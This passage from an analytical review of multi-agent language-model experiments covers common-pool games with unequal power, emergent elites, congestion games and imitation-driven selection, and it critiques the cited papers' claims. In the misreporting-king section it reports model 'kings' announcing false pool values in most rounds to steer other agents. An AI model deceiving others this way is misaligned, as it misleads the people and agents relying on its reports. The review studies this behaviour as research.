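The money left then doubles, up to the cap of $120, much as the fish do in the fishery. If less than $12 is left, the pool collapses for good. A run lasts at most twelve rounds, and the agents know how many remain. There are four versions:

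- In the symmetric game, four "citizens" choose at the same moment.
- In the boss game, three "workers" choose first. The boss sees what each of them took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- In the king game, three "peasants" choose first, and the king can then take everything that is left.
- In the misreporting game, the king also announces how much is in the pool before the peasants choose. The announcement can be false, and the peasants don't see the true figure.

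### What taking money gains and costs

An agent that takes $3 gains 1 but loses 0.75 from its share of what is left, so it comes out 0.25 ahead. Each of the other three agents loses 0.75, and the group loses 2. In a single round, each agent therefore earns the most by taking $30. If all four do so, they earn 40 in total, compared with 120 if they take nothing.

The agents can take $60 from a full pool each round, or $15 each, without shrinking it. That pays the group 80 a round, which is less than it earns by taking nothing. Borah's efficiency score doesn't reflect this because it comes from the fishery, where fish have value only once caught. GPT-4o's citizens scored 81% and GPT-5's scored 100%, yet GPT-4o's citizens earned more over the twelve rounds (1,052 against 925).

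Suppose three peasants take $12 each from a full pool, which leaves $84 for the king.

| King takes | King's payoff this round | Pool next round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 21 | $120 |
| $24 | 23 | $120 |
| $84 | 28 | Empty |

If the peasants keep taking $12 a round, a king that takes $24 for eleven rounds and everything in the last earns $281, while one that takes everything in the first round earns $28. Even a purely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round, so a king that empties the pool in the first is planning badly.

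The king's power also changes the peasants' incentives. If a peasant expects the king to take whatever is left, it expects no share of the remaining pool, so taking another $3 gains it the full 1 instead of 0.25. That expectation makes the incentive to take more four times as strong, even if the king would have shown restraint.

### Which groups survived

Borah ran each of eleven models five times in each version. The table shows the number of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds. The last column shows the average share of the remaining money that the king took each round in the king game.

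| Model | Symmetric | Boss | King | Misreporting king | King's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
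| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Total of 55 runs | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 | – |

The survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that could misreport, compared with each model's own symmetric runs. More capable models did not reliably do better, since GPT-4o survived every king run and the newer GPT-5 survived none.

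Across the eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the king took a larger share of the remaining money, with a correlation of −0.86. Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource. But the rules guarantee part of this correlation, because a king that takes 96% of what is left pushes the pool below the $12 threshold at once. The average share can also be misleading. Llama's king took 80% in the first round and nothing in the second, when the peasants had left only $3, so its average share was 40%.

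### The same power, used differently

When GPT-4o-mini played the king, it usually ended the game in the first round. In one run, it calculated its payoff for that round alone and took $72 of the $78 available, which earned it 25.5. That was about a tenth of the roughly 258 that each GPT-4o-mini citizen earned over twelve rounds of the symmetric game.

In a separate test of fifty questions, GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount every time. It could do the calculation but didn't use it when acting as king, like the people in Proto and colleagues' experiments who knew a rule and failed to apply it. The prompt may be part of the reason, since it gives the formula for "your payoff this month" but no goal for the year.

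GPT-5's groups failed for a different reason. In the boss game, the boss took about $30 a round and the three workers about $9 each. The total, about $57, was just under the sustainable $60, so the pool refilled every time. The workers kept the pool from running down by taking less to offset the boss's share, which was more than three times each of theirs. On these figures, the boss earned 25.75 a round and each worker 18.75.

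In the king game, GPT-5's peasants took about $16 each in the first round and the king took about $26. The king took less than the boss had, although it had no limit, but the group still overdrew the pool because the peasants took so much more than the workers had. One peasant argued that taking as much as possible gave it the "highest guaranteed payoff" in case the king emptied the pool. Peasants running on o3 and o4-mini gave similar arguments. Borah attributes the collapses mainly to uncapped extraction by the leader, but for GPT-5 the peasants' expectations seem to have mattered at least as much.

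Llama's agents made a third kind of mistake. The peasants took a sustainable $15 each, the king took $60, and the pool shrank to $30. The peasants then took only $9 each, but this left $3. Like the GPT-4-turbo groups in the fishery, they failed to adjust to a smaller stock.

GPT-4o, playing the king, took moderate amounts for eleven rounds and then about $75 in the last. Its response in that round began, "This is the final month, so there is no need to consider sustainability." Unlike Teo's small models, it took the end of the game into account.

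Gemini-3.1-Flash reversed the usual roles in the king game. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while the king exceeded that share in only one of twelve rounds. The pool survived because the king, the most powerful agent, took little enough to offset the peasants' excess.

### A king that can lie

Kings played by the six models in Borah's main study announced a false pool value in 108 of 115 rounds. The prompt practically invites this by stating that the announcement "does not need to match the true pool value". Kings mostly announced too little, which could persuade the peasants to take less and leave more for the king. GPT-4o-mini's kings announced too much, once claiming that a pool capped at $120 held $150.

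Peasants can easily detect a false announcement in the first round because their own prompt lists the pool's value as $120. One o3 peasant pointed out that it knew the true figure. Groups of o4-mini agents lasted only 1.2 rounds on average in the misreporting game, even though the model correctly judged every announcement it saw in a separate test.

A king that lies also isn't necessarily greedy. Understating the pool can help protect it if the king then takes little or nothing. In one run, an o3 king announced $80 when the pool held $120, waited for the peasants to take $60, and then took nothing so that the pool would refill.

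The option to lie shortened survival by an average of only 0.7 rounds compared with the ordinary king game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It had a clearer effect on who got the money, making payoffs less equal and raising the king's share of the remaining pool by about nine percentage points.

### Titles, temperature and the $30 limit

Words like "king" and "peasant" have many literary associations, so the models might have been acting out a story. To check, Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and reran the king game with two models. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs, and GPT-4o still survived in all five. But the ordinary king's prompt also includes the phrase "sovereign right" and states that the king may take everything if it chooses. That wording might act as a hint, which changing the title alone wouldn't rule out.

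Most runs used a temperature of zero, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. At three higher temperatures, GPT-4o-mini's groups survived every symmetric run but no king run. GPT-4o became a little less reliable as king and lost one run in five at the two highest temperatures.

The low temperature weakens the evidence from repeated runs, because five runs that hardly vary provide little more evidence than one. In the king game, groups of Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Grok showed no variation, with each model's total earnings identical in all five runs.

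The $30 limit on what a boss can take is the closest thing to a remedy in SovSim. Among the six models in the main study, pools lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king. GPT-5 improved the most, with its pools lasting all twelve rounds instead of about four. The limit wasn't enough for GPT-4o-mini. In one run, its workers took $48 in total and the boss took the full $30, which left $42 and shrank the next round's pool to $84.

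The boss has the same right to take money as the workers and differs from them only in moving last with full information. Comparing the boss game with the symmetric game tests the effect of moving last, and comparing it with the king game tests the effect of removing the limit on how much the last mover can take. Borah didn't test an unlimited agent that chooses at the same time as the others, so we can't tell how much of the harm comes from the king's unlimited right to take money alone and how much depends on seeing what everyone else took.

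Borah also never mixed models within a group. A GPT-4o king might sustain a group of GPT-4o-mini peasants, and a GPT-4o-mini king would probably ruin a group of GPT-4o peasants. Testing both combinations would help separate the effect of the king's model from that of the peasants' model.

### How people behave as bosses and kings

Cox, Ostrom and Walker had 280 students at two American universities each play once, in groups of four. With a common pool, a boss did not significantly change the group's earnings, but a king lowered them sharply. Peasants left significantly less in the pool than citizens. The experiment had only eight boss groups and nine symmetric ones, so it could have missed a moderate effect of the boss.

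Some groups played a public goods version with identical payoffs, in which each player began with $10 of their own and contributions to a shared fund tripled. The king could take money from that fund. The peasants left or contributed similar amounts in both versions, but kings in the public goods version took only 63 cents more from the fund than they put in, while kings in the common-pool version took about $18 beyond the ordinary $30 limit.

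Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. Peasants who contribute their own money are being generous to the king, and people tend to return generosity. In the common pool, the money starts out shared, so whatever the peasants take seems to reduce what the king could have had. Borah left out the public goods version. Adding it would show whether language-model kings also respond to the difference between giving and refraining from taking.

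These human kings appear to have taken about $48 in the first round, not the $18.16 that Borah reports. Cox and colleagues chart $30 minus the king's extraction, so $18.16 appears to be only the amount taken beyond $30. Borah uses the lower figure to conclude that GPT-4o, whose king took $17.40 in that round, is the closest model to the human kings. The next table uses the corrected figure.

| King and peasants | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took | King's share |
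| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | $17 | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $12 | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $20 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $16 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $27 | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15 | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $15 | $76 | $73 | 96% |

On these numbers, GPT-4o's king was far more restrained than people, and GPT-4o-mini's took about 50% more than a human king rather than four times as much. The comparison is still uneven because the students played a single round and had no future income to protect, while the models were in the first of twelve rounds. GPT-4o's last round is a better match, and its king took about $75 in that round, well above the human average.

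*Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) is a closer human comparison because people played repeatedly. Unequal power again made groups less efficient, especially when players took from a common stock. In that version, the players who moved first earned less than the one who moved last. The effect on efficiency therefore has the same direction in people and models. The experiment gave the powerful player both better information and wider choices, so it can't separate their effects either.

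### Influence without assigned power

SovSim's rules create a powerful agent. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) looked for one that emerges without such a rule. They had groups of 8 to 512 agents work together on coding, planning and question-answering tasks. All the agents in a run had the same model, prompt and tools, and none was told to lead.

Venkatesh and Cui divide the work into claims, the intermediate results that agents produce at each step. An agent can split a task into parts, revise an earlier claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one. Each new claim refers to the ones it builds on, so all the claims that descend from one original claim form a tree, which they call a cascade. They recorded more than 1.5 million such steps.

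Most cascades are small and a few are very large. Their sizes follow a power law up to a cutoff, with an exponent between 2 and 3, which means that cascades at least ten times as large are roughly 10 to 100 times as rare. Venkatesh and Cui think this happens because claims that attract attention early get more of it later, much as well-connected websites attract new links.

To find an elite, they measure the share of claims in a cascade that come from its most active agents. If 20 agents produce 100 claims and the two most active produce 30 of them, the top tenth has a 30% share, three times what an equal division would give. They find that the work becomes concentrated in a small group of agents, and that this concentration increases with the number of agents.

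Some concentration would occur even without a snowball effect. If a society has 512 agents and a cascade contains only ten claims, at most ten agents can have produced them. Venkatesh and Cui therefore also calculate the share among active agents only. Chance would still make some active agents busier than others, so the concentration has to exceed what random assignment would produce to indicate a snowball effect.

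The agents weren't always equal in position, either. In some runs they were connected in a star or a hierarchy, where a central agent naturally handles more traffic, and one arrangement routed work by reputation. Fully connected groups are the cleanest test of whether an elite forms among agents that start out equal.

Agents in larger societies also split tasks and contradicted each other more often, but their merging of claims didn't keep pace. Venkatesh and Cui wrote a rule that prompts agents to merge their results when a cascade has grown much faster than it has been consolidated. With this rule, task success improved, especially where the imbalance had been greatest.

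An agent's share of the claims in this study measures its activity rather than its power. An agent can write many claims that nobody uses, or one that settles the whole task. The tasks also involve no conflicting payoffs, so an active agent may just be doing most of the work, as some of the GPT-6-Luna copies did at the river. To test whether active agents gain power, an experimenter could give a society a shared budget and measure whether the agents that produce the most claims also receive more of the money.

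## Competition for scarce capacity in mixed populations

The king in SovSim could empty the pool because the rules let it take more than any other agent. Agents with equal rights can also overload a shared resource if too many try to use it at once. This can happen with charging stations, servers and radio channels, because each is worth using only if few enough others are using it.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that more sophisticated agents can overload scarce capacity more often. But his main experiment doesn't vary how well the agents reason, so it can't support the claim in the paper's title. There is better evidence that agents crowd together when they react alike, whatever their ability.

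### The El Farol bar and the minority game

The El Farol Bar game, in which Llama agents nearly always stayed home, comes from a problem that the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994 about a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, people who go score above 0 only if attendance is at or below a threshold, and people who stay home score 0. Nobody knows the others' plans, so people must decide based only on past attendance.

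If everyone expects the bar to be quiet, everyone goes and the forecast is wrong. Arthur gave his simulated people several rules of thumb for predicting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the opposite of last week", and each person used whichever had predicted best lately. Attendance then fluctuated around the threshold. According to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), the variety of rules kept the group from getting stuck in a cycle of full and empty nights.

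Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang later reduced the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. A player who avoids the crowd therefore wins, whereas staying home in Arthur's game only avoids a loss.

Neither game is a social dilemma. Suppose seven agents share two charging points. An agent does better by going if fewer than two others are going, and by staying away otherwise. Neither choice is always best, unlike defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Every outcome in which exactly two agents go is a Nash equilibrium and uses both charging points without overloading them. *Epistemic Horizon Minority Games* (2026) notes that Robert Rosenthal proved such equilibria exist for congestion games in general.

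Here the agents only have to choose differently from one another, whereas the public goods and harvest games that mixed groups played required somebody to give something up for the group. The agents may still disagree about which two should go.

### Agents that react alike

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road, so every trip takes 60 minutes if drivers split evenly. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, about 96% of the agents stayed on one road and the average rose to 95 minutes.

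With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, any one of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching roads while the others stayed. The agents were therefore hurting themselves as well as the group, and a selfish agent that understood the situation would have switched.

Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning averaged 62 minutes. Some people habitually took the recommended road and others habitually avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 GPT agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged 80. The gap was large because the agents all made the same mistake, and the people needed only to notice which road was faster.

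A second experiment, in Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari's *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), tested directly whether differences within a group help. Nine agents each had one last chance to get a job processed. One server could take six jobs and the other two, so the group could finish at most eight. Copies of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol nearly all chose the larger server, which finished six jobs while the smaller one went unused. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed, instead of having a six-in-nine chance.

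The experimenters then added a number to each prompt without saying what it was for. The nine copies of GPT-6.1 Sol finished 5.12 jobs on average when they all got the same number and 7.25 when each got a different one. Both conditions used the same set of numbers, grouped differently, and the agents chose the larger server about equally often overall (160 times in 216 decisions against 158). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved in the same way, from 5.50 to 7.25. Giving agents different inputs helps only if the model's choices respond to them, and Claude Haiku's copies all chose the larger server whatever number they saw.

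### From a forecast to a decision

Johnson used seven agents running on six small models, with one model appearing twice. In each of 500 rounds, every agent either tried to use a resource with between one and six places or held back. The agents didn't know how many places or how many other agents there were. Each decision took four steps:

1. The model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,".
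2. The model predicts the next number, and the surrounding program reads off the probability it gives to each digit from 0 to 7.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of every digit that doesn't exceed the number of places. The sum, f, is the forecast chance that the resource won't be overloaded.
4. The program combines f with the agent's disposition p, a number between 0 and 1, and flips a weighted coin to decide whether the agent tries.

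The chance that the agent tries is

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. If the model forecasts a 30% chance that there will be room, the first agent tries 30% of the time and the second tries 70% of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast.

If the number of agents that try for a place doesn't exceed the number of places, those that tried score +1 and those that held back score −1. If it does, the scores are reversed.

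### Five kinds of population

Johnson compared five levels of what he calls sophistication.

| Level | Models | Learning | Groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Learning means that an agent's p changes over time by small random amounts, while the language model itself stays the same. At level 5, a program also sorts agents with similar values of p into groups, which Johnson calls "tribes", and lets agents leave a group when their loyalty is low. The language models do not propose or discuss these groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form similar ones by themselves.

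When the resource had places for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 overloaded it least often and level 2 most often. When it had places for more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and overload almost disappeared. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

Forming groups made agents overload the resource less often when places were scarce and more often when they were plentiful. With two places, agents at level 5 overloaded it 11.9 percentage points less often than those at level 4. With ten places and 15 agents, they overloaded it 8.9 points more often.

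Johnson therefore suggests that a city where seven electric cars share two charging stations should give the cars identical, cheap software, but that with five stations it should pay for different models that learn.

### How group sizes affect demand

At level 5, the seven agents usually split into three followers, three opposers and one agent that acts alone. Johnson explains the results by the sizes of these groups. If g agents always act together, they add either g or nothing to demand, so the variance they contribute is proportional to g². Groups of three, three and one give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, while a single herd of seven gives 7² = 49 and seven independent agents give 7. On this account, demand varies less when the agents split into groups than when they form a single herd, but more than when they act independently.

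This calculation has two problems. First, adding the squares assumes that the groups act independently, but followers and opposers tend to do opposite things. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*, which analyses simulated players of the minority game, measures the fluctuations from two opposed crowds by the square of the difference in their sizes. For two crowds of three, that difference is zero, so the theory predicts that demand would barely swing.

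Second, smaller swings in demand don't prevent overload if average demand is already too high. Suppose each group flips a fair coin to decide whether all its members try for a place. With two places, a herd of seven overloads them half the time, whereas groups of three, three and one overload them three-quarters of the time, because either group of three is enough to cause an overload. The comparison of 19 with 49 therefore can't by itself explain why groups help when places are scarce.

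Johnson's other explanation fits the crossover better. If one group of three tries for places while its opponents hold back, three agents are competing, or four if the single agent joins in. That is too many for two places but not for four.

### What coin flips alone would do

The crossover may occur without groups or language models. Johnson starts the seven values of p at equal intervals from 0 to 1, so they add up to 3.5. If all the models make the same forecast f, average demand is 3.5 × f + 3.5 × (1 − f) = 3.5. Followers and opposers balance out, so about half the agents try each round, regardless of the forecast or the number of places.

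Johnson labels Level 1 a population of identical language models, but its agents simply try with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With two places and seven agents, that is 2/7. The chance that nobody tries is (5/7)⁷, or 9.5%. Exactly one agent tries in 26.6% of rounds, and exactly two try in 31.9%. In the remaining 32%, more than two agents try and the resource is overloaded.

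The next table compares this rule with seven agents that each flip a fair coin.

| Places | Overload, each tries with probability places ÷ 7 | Overload, each flips a fair coin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The columns cross between three and four places, where Johnson's curves cross, because the two rules are the same when there are half as many places as agents. The coin flippers also come close to his results at both ends of the range. With one place, his group-forming agents overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with 94% for the coin flippers. Coin flips don't explain the difference between levels 4 and 5, so forming groups seems to have had some effect.

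The comparison also gives the simplest agents, Level 1, information that the others lack. An agent can try for a place with probability 2/7 only if its designer knows there are two places and seven agents. Level 1 does well under scarcity because its designer built in the right access rate, so its success is not evidence that less intelligent agents cope better. A more capable agent with the same information could follow the same rule.

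Johnson's ladder also does not measure intelligence in the usual sense. The models have between 124 and 410 million parameters, and the largest is smaller than the smallest Qwen model that Teo tested. They continue a list of digits without reasoning about the game. Higher levels add diversity, learning and groups, but no level uses a more capable model than another. Johnson defends the small models as realistic for devices that must run without an internet connection. That is a reasonable case for studying them, but the experiments do not test the claim in the paper's title.

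### Winning without using the resource

Johnson reports that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails. When the resource had one place, followers in the group-forming population won 84.2% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds.

The followers won mostly by holding back. After many rounds of high demand, a model predicts that there will probably be no room, so a follower rarely tries to use the resource. Its opponents try more often, cause the overload and lose. At most one agent can have used the resource successfully in each of the 8.5% of rounds without an overload. An agent that never tried would have won roughly nine rounds out of ten, slightly more than the followers did.

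Scoring restraint this way makes sense if a failed attempt uses battery power and all that matters is whether an agent predicted the crowd correctly. It makes less sense for the charging stations in Johnson's example, where a car that stays away during an overload still has an empty battery. Under Arthur's payoffs, nearly all of those wins would be worth 0. The result shows that some agents can avoid a crowd that others create, but not that they can get the resource for themselves.

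### The companion study of larger models

Johnson cites a companion study as a check that the results aren't due to using small models. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) used commercial models that read the rules and reason in words. Three or four agents competed for one or two places over 30 to 100 rounds. Unlike the small models, these agents knew the number of players and places. They saw recent attendance but couldn't talk to each other. As before, an agent that held back during an overload scored a win.

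The main comparison had four agents and two places:

| Agents | Rounds with overload |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku | 53.8% |
| Each tries with probability 1/2 (calculated) | 31.25% |

Mori and Johnson call this a "model-size inversion" but acknowledge that size wasn't the only difference. Across their 43 runs, they varied the models, the number of agents and places, the agents' personalities and the source of randomness. Some agents had 15% of their decisions flipped at random, while others relied on the model's own randomness. The paper gives no margins of error for the two percentages.

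Personality could easily account for a gap of 19 points. Some prompts told agents that they were cautious, optimistic, contrarian or inclined to follow trends. In groups of three larger models with one place, these instructions moved overload much further than model size did:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
| --- | --- |
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
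| Optimistic | 89% |

Other prompts can bias agents' choices without mentioning personality. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes going to the bar as "usually the better choice".

Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choice at the same time. If each of N agents tries with probability q and any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of demand is

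N × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With four agents, a correlation of 0.5 makes the variance two and a half times as large. But correlation alone can't produce an overload rate of 72.5%. Overloading two places takes at least three requests, so average demand must have been at least 0.725 × 3, or about 2.2, which is more than the capacity of two however closely the agents' choices matched.

A higher request rate among the larger models could explain the whole difference. Four independent agents that each try 74% of the time would overload two places in about 72% of rounds, and agents that try 64% of the time would do so in about 55%. In the groups with a shared personality, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated by Mori and Johnson's own measure, even among the optimists.

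Another result is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% figure. Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents into three behavioural types, and 19 of the 20 agents from large-model runs with four players fell into a type with 42 members. On average, members of this type made a request during an overload in only 21% of rounds. If 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, with at least three requests in each, those 20 agents would have to average at least 54%. Even if the type's other 23 members never contributed to an overload, its average would still exceed 21%. The two figures can both be right only if they come from different runs.

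The "tribes" in this study are three behavioural types. Nearly half the agents requested the resource in about 85% of rounds, about a quarter did so in 59%, and the rest in 20%. The researchers chose the number of types, and the method divides agents into however many they choose. It doesn't show that agents of the same type recognised one another or acted together.

### Reasoning and memory as tests of ability

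Ezaki and colleagues ran a cleaner test in the road game, changing the reasoning setting while keeping the model the same. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 92 minutes without reasoning, 70 with low reasoning effort and 75 with medium effort. Reasoning reduced the crowding but did not remove it. Copies of GPT-6 Luna never locked onto one road without reasoning, but at medium effort they did so in all ten runs, including the five without the warning. More reasoning can therefore ease or worsen congestion, depending on the model.

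Unlike either comparison, an older simulation put agents of unequal ability into the same population, though it did not use language models. In *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues had 101 simple programs play the minority game. Some could use the last three results to choose their next move, and others could use the last six. Each program had seven randomly chosen strategies and used whichever had done best so far.

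Programs with the same memory length often ended up using the same strategy, so they crowded into the same option. Mixing short-memory and long-memory programs reduced this crowding because the two kinds looked at different stretches of history. A mixed population won more in total than a population of either kind alone, and it did best with about 35 short-memory and 65 long-memory programs.

Longer memory also helped individual programs. At most 50 of the 101 programs can win a round, so the average program in any population wins less than half the time. But when at least 45 or so of the programs had short memories, those with long memories won more than half the time by exploiting patterns that the short-memory programs left in the results. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters replaced the real history with a random one.

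The long-memory programs didn't necessarily gain at the short-memory programs' expense. With more than about 60 short-memory programs in the population, those programs won as often as they did among their own kind, while the long-memory programs still came out ahead. The gain for the whole population depended on each program having enough strategies to choose from. When each had only two, mixing the two types no longer produced a clear peak in total winnings, although long-memory programs could still win more than half the time if they were a small minority.

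## Which behaviours spread when users copy successful agents

The long-memory programs in the minority game did best while short-memory programs were common. If the owners of short-memory programs had noticed this and switched, each switch would have shrunk the advantage. People who run language-model agents can also switch, since they choose the model and its instructions and can change either when someone else's agent earns more. Their choices then act as selection, in place of births and deaths, and change the mix of behaviour in the population even though no agent has learned anything.

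### The imitation rule

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulate 512 users. Each user has a model and an attitude, meaning an instruction to be either collective or selfish. In every generation the agents play in groups, and then each user looks at one other user, picked at random, and adopts that user's model and attitude with probability

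1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

Payoffs range from 0 to 1, and β, which sets how strongly users respond to a difference in payoff, is 1 in the main runs. A user then switches half the time if both earned the same, 62% of the time if the other earned 0.5 more, and 73% of the time if the other earned 1 more. Even a user who earned 1 more than the other copies them 27% of the time. A type therefore spreads only if it earns more on average over many comparisons. Each generation, a user's model or attitude also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

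One of the games in the study is a public goods game in which each agent either keeps one unit or contributes it, and the pot doubles. In groups of four, the payoffs for one round are these:

| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each free-rider earns | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | – | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 |

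Which type of agent spreads depends on how the agents are grouped. Free-riders earn 1 more than cooperators in every mixed group, but a group of only cooperators earns twice as much as a group of only free-riders. For example, if four cooperators play in one group and four free-riders in another, the cooperators earn 2 each and the free-riders 1, so users tend to copy the cooperators. If each group instead has two of each type, the cooperators earn 1 each and the free-riders 2, so users tend to copy the free-riders.

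When a large population forms groups at random, free-riders earn 0.5 more on average whatever the mix. Agents that always cooperate therefore die out.

Repeated play can preserve cooperation if cooperators follow the Grim strategy, which means they permanently stop contributing once someone free-rides. Over twenty rounds, each agent in a group of four Grim players earns 40, while a free-rider grouped with three Grim players earns 21.5. When groups of four are formed at random, Grim players earn more than free-riders once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64 they would need to make up about 95%, because a single free-rider ends cooperation and most groups that large would contain one.

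### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

An earlier study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), looked at selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies in words instead of choosing individual moves, and ChatGPT-4o then turned these strategies into short programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompts. One prompt described the game directly, another also had the model criticise and revise its strategy, and the third presented the game as a story, such as a trade negotiation.

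The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the same payoffs as in Press and Dyson's example, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. Selection followed a Moran process, a standard model from evolutionary biology. Twelve players, all using strategies written by the same language model, play one another. The simulation then copies one player, chosen with probability proportional to its total payoff, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This repeats until only one attitude is left. If all attitudes did equally well, each one's chance of taking over would equal its starting share, which is a third when the three start in equal numbers.

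When aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies started in equal numbers, aggressive ones took over in 13% to 19% of runs with ChatGPT-4o, depending on the prompt, and in 4% to 16% with Claude. Cooperative or neutral strategies took over in the rest. These two behaved almost identically, usually cooperating at first and then roughly copying the other player's moves.

The payoffs under ChatGPT-4o's direct prompt explain why. When an aggressive strategy played a cooperative one, it won the match, earning 2.09 per round to the other's 1.55. But two cooperative strategies earned 3.00 each when they played each other, while two aggressive ones earned only 1.81 each. In an evenly split population, aggressive players average about 2.08 and cooperative players 2.47, so aggressive players, like extortioners, lose ground in the population even though they beat their opponents.

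That changes if aggressive players start as the majority. When eight of the twelve are aggressive, both kinds average 1.94, so neither has an advantage. The aggressive strategies took over in 66% of these runs, almost exactly their starting share.

Claude's aggressive strategies did worse, taking over in only 36% of runs from the same start. With the direct prompt, they provoked retaliation and earned 1.42, almost the same as the 1.41 that cooperative strategies earned. Claude's populations were safer partly because Claude was bad at writing aggressive strategies, and that part of the difference doesn't show that Claude is more cooperative.

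### When moves go wrong

Willis and colleagues also ran matches in which every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. With the direct prompt, the payoff per round in pairs of cooperative strategies fell from 3.00 to 2.62 for ChatGPT-4o and from 2.99 to 2.07 for Claude. If both players had kept cooperating regardless, the errors would have lowered each player's payoff by only about 0.11 per round, so most of the loss came from retaliation against accidental defections.

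When populations started evenly split, errors made aggressive agents take over more often with both models and all three prompts. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide deliberate defection, since a player can't tell whether its opponent defected by accident or to exploit it.

A simpler explanation may be chance. Errors brought the payoffs of the different attitudes closer together, so chance had more influence on which one took over, and chance alone would give aggressive strategies a third of the takeovers. In the clearest case, Claude with the revision prompt, aggressive strategies earned slightly less than the others against every kind of opponent but still took over in 37% of runs.

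### The same test with newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and ran each condition 500 times instead of 100. The table shows the percentage of runs in which aggressive strategies took over. Each cell gives the results for the direct, story and revision prompts, in that order.

| Model | Even start | Even start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
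| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 / 13 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 28 | 66 / 35 / 49 | 59 / 60 / 63 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 / 12 / 4 | 14 / 31 / 25 | 22 / 46 / 28 | 52 / 66 / 60 |
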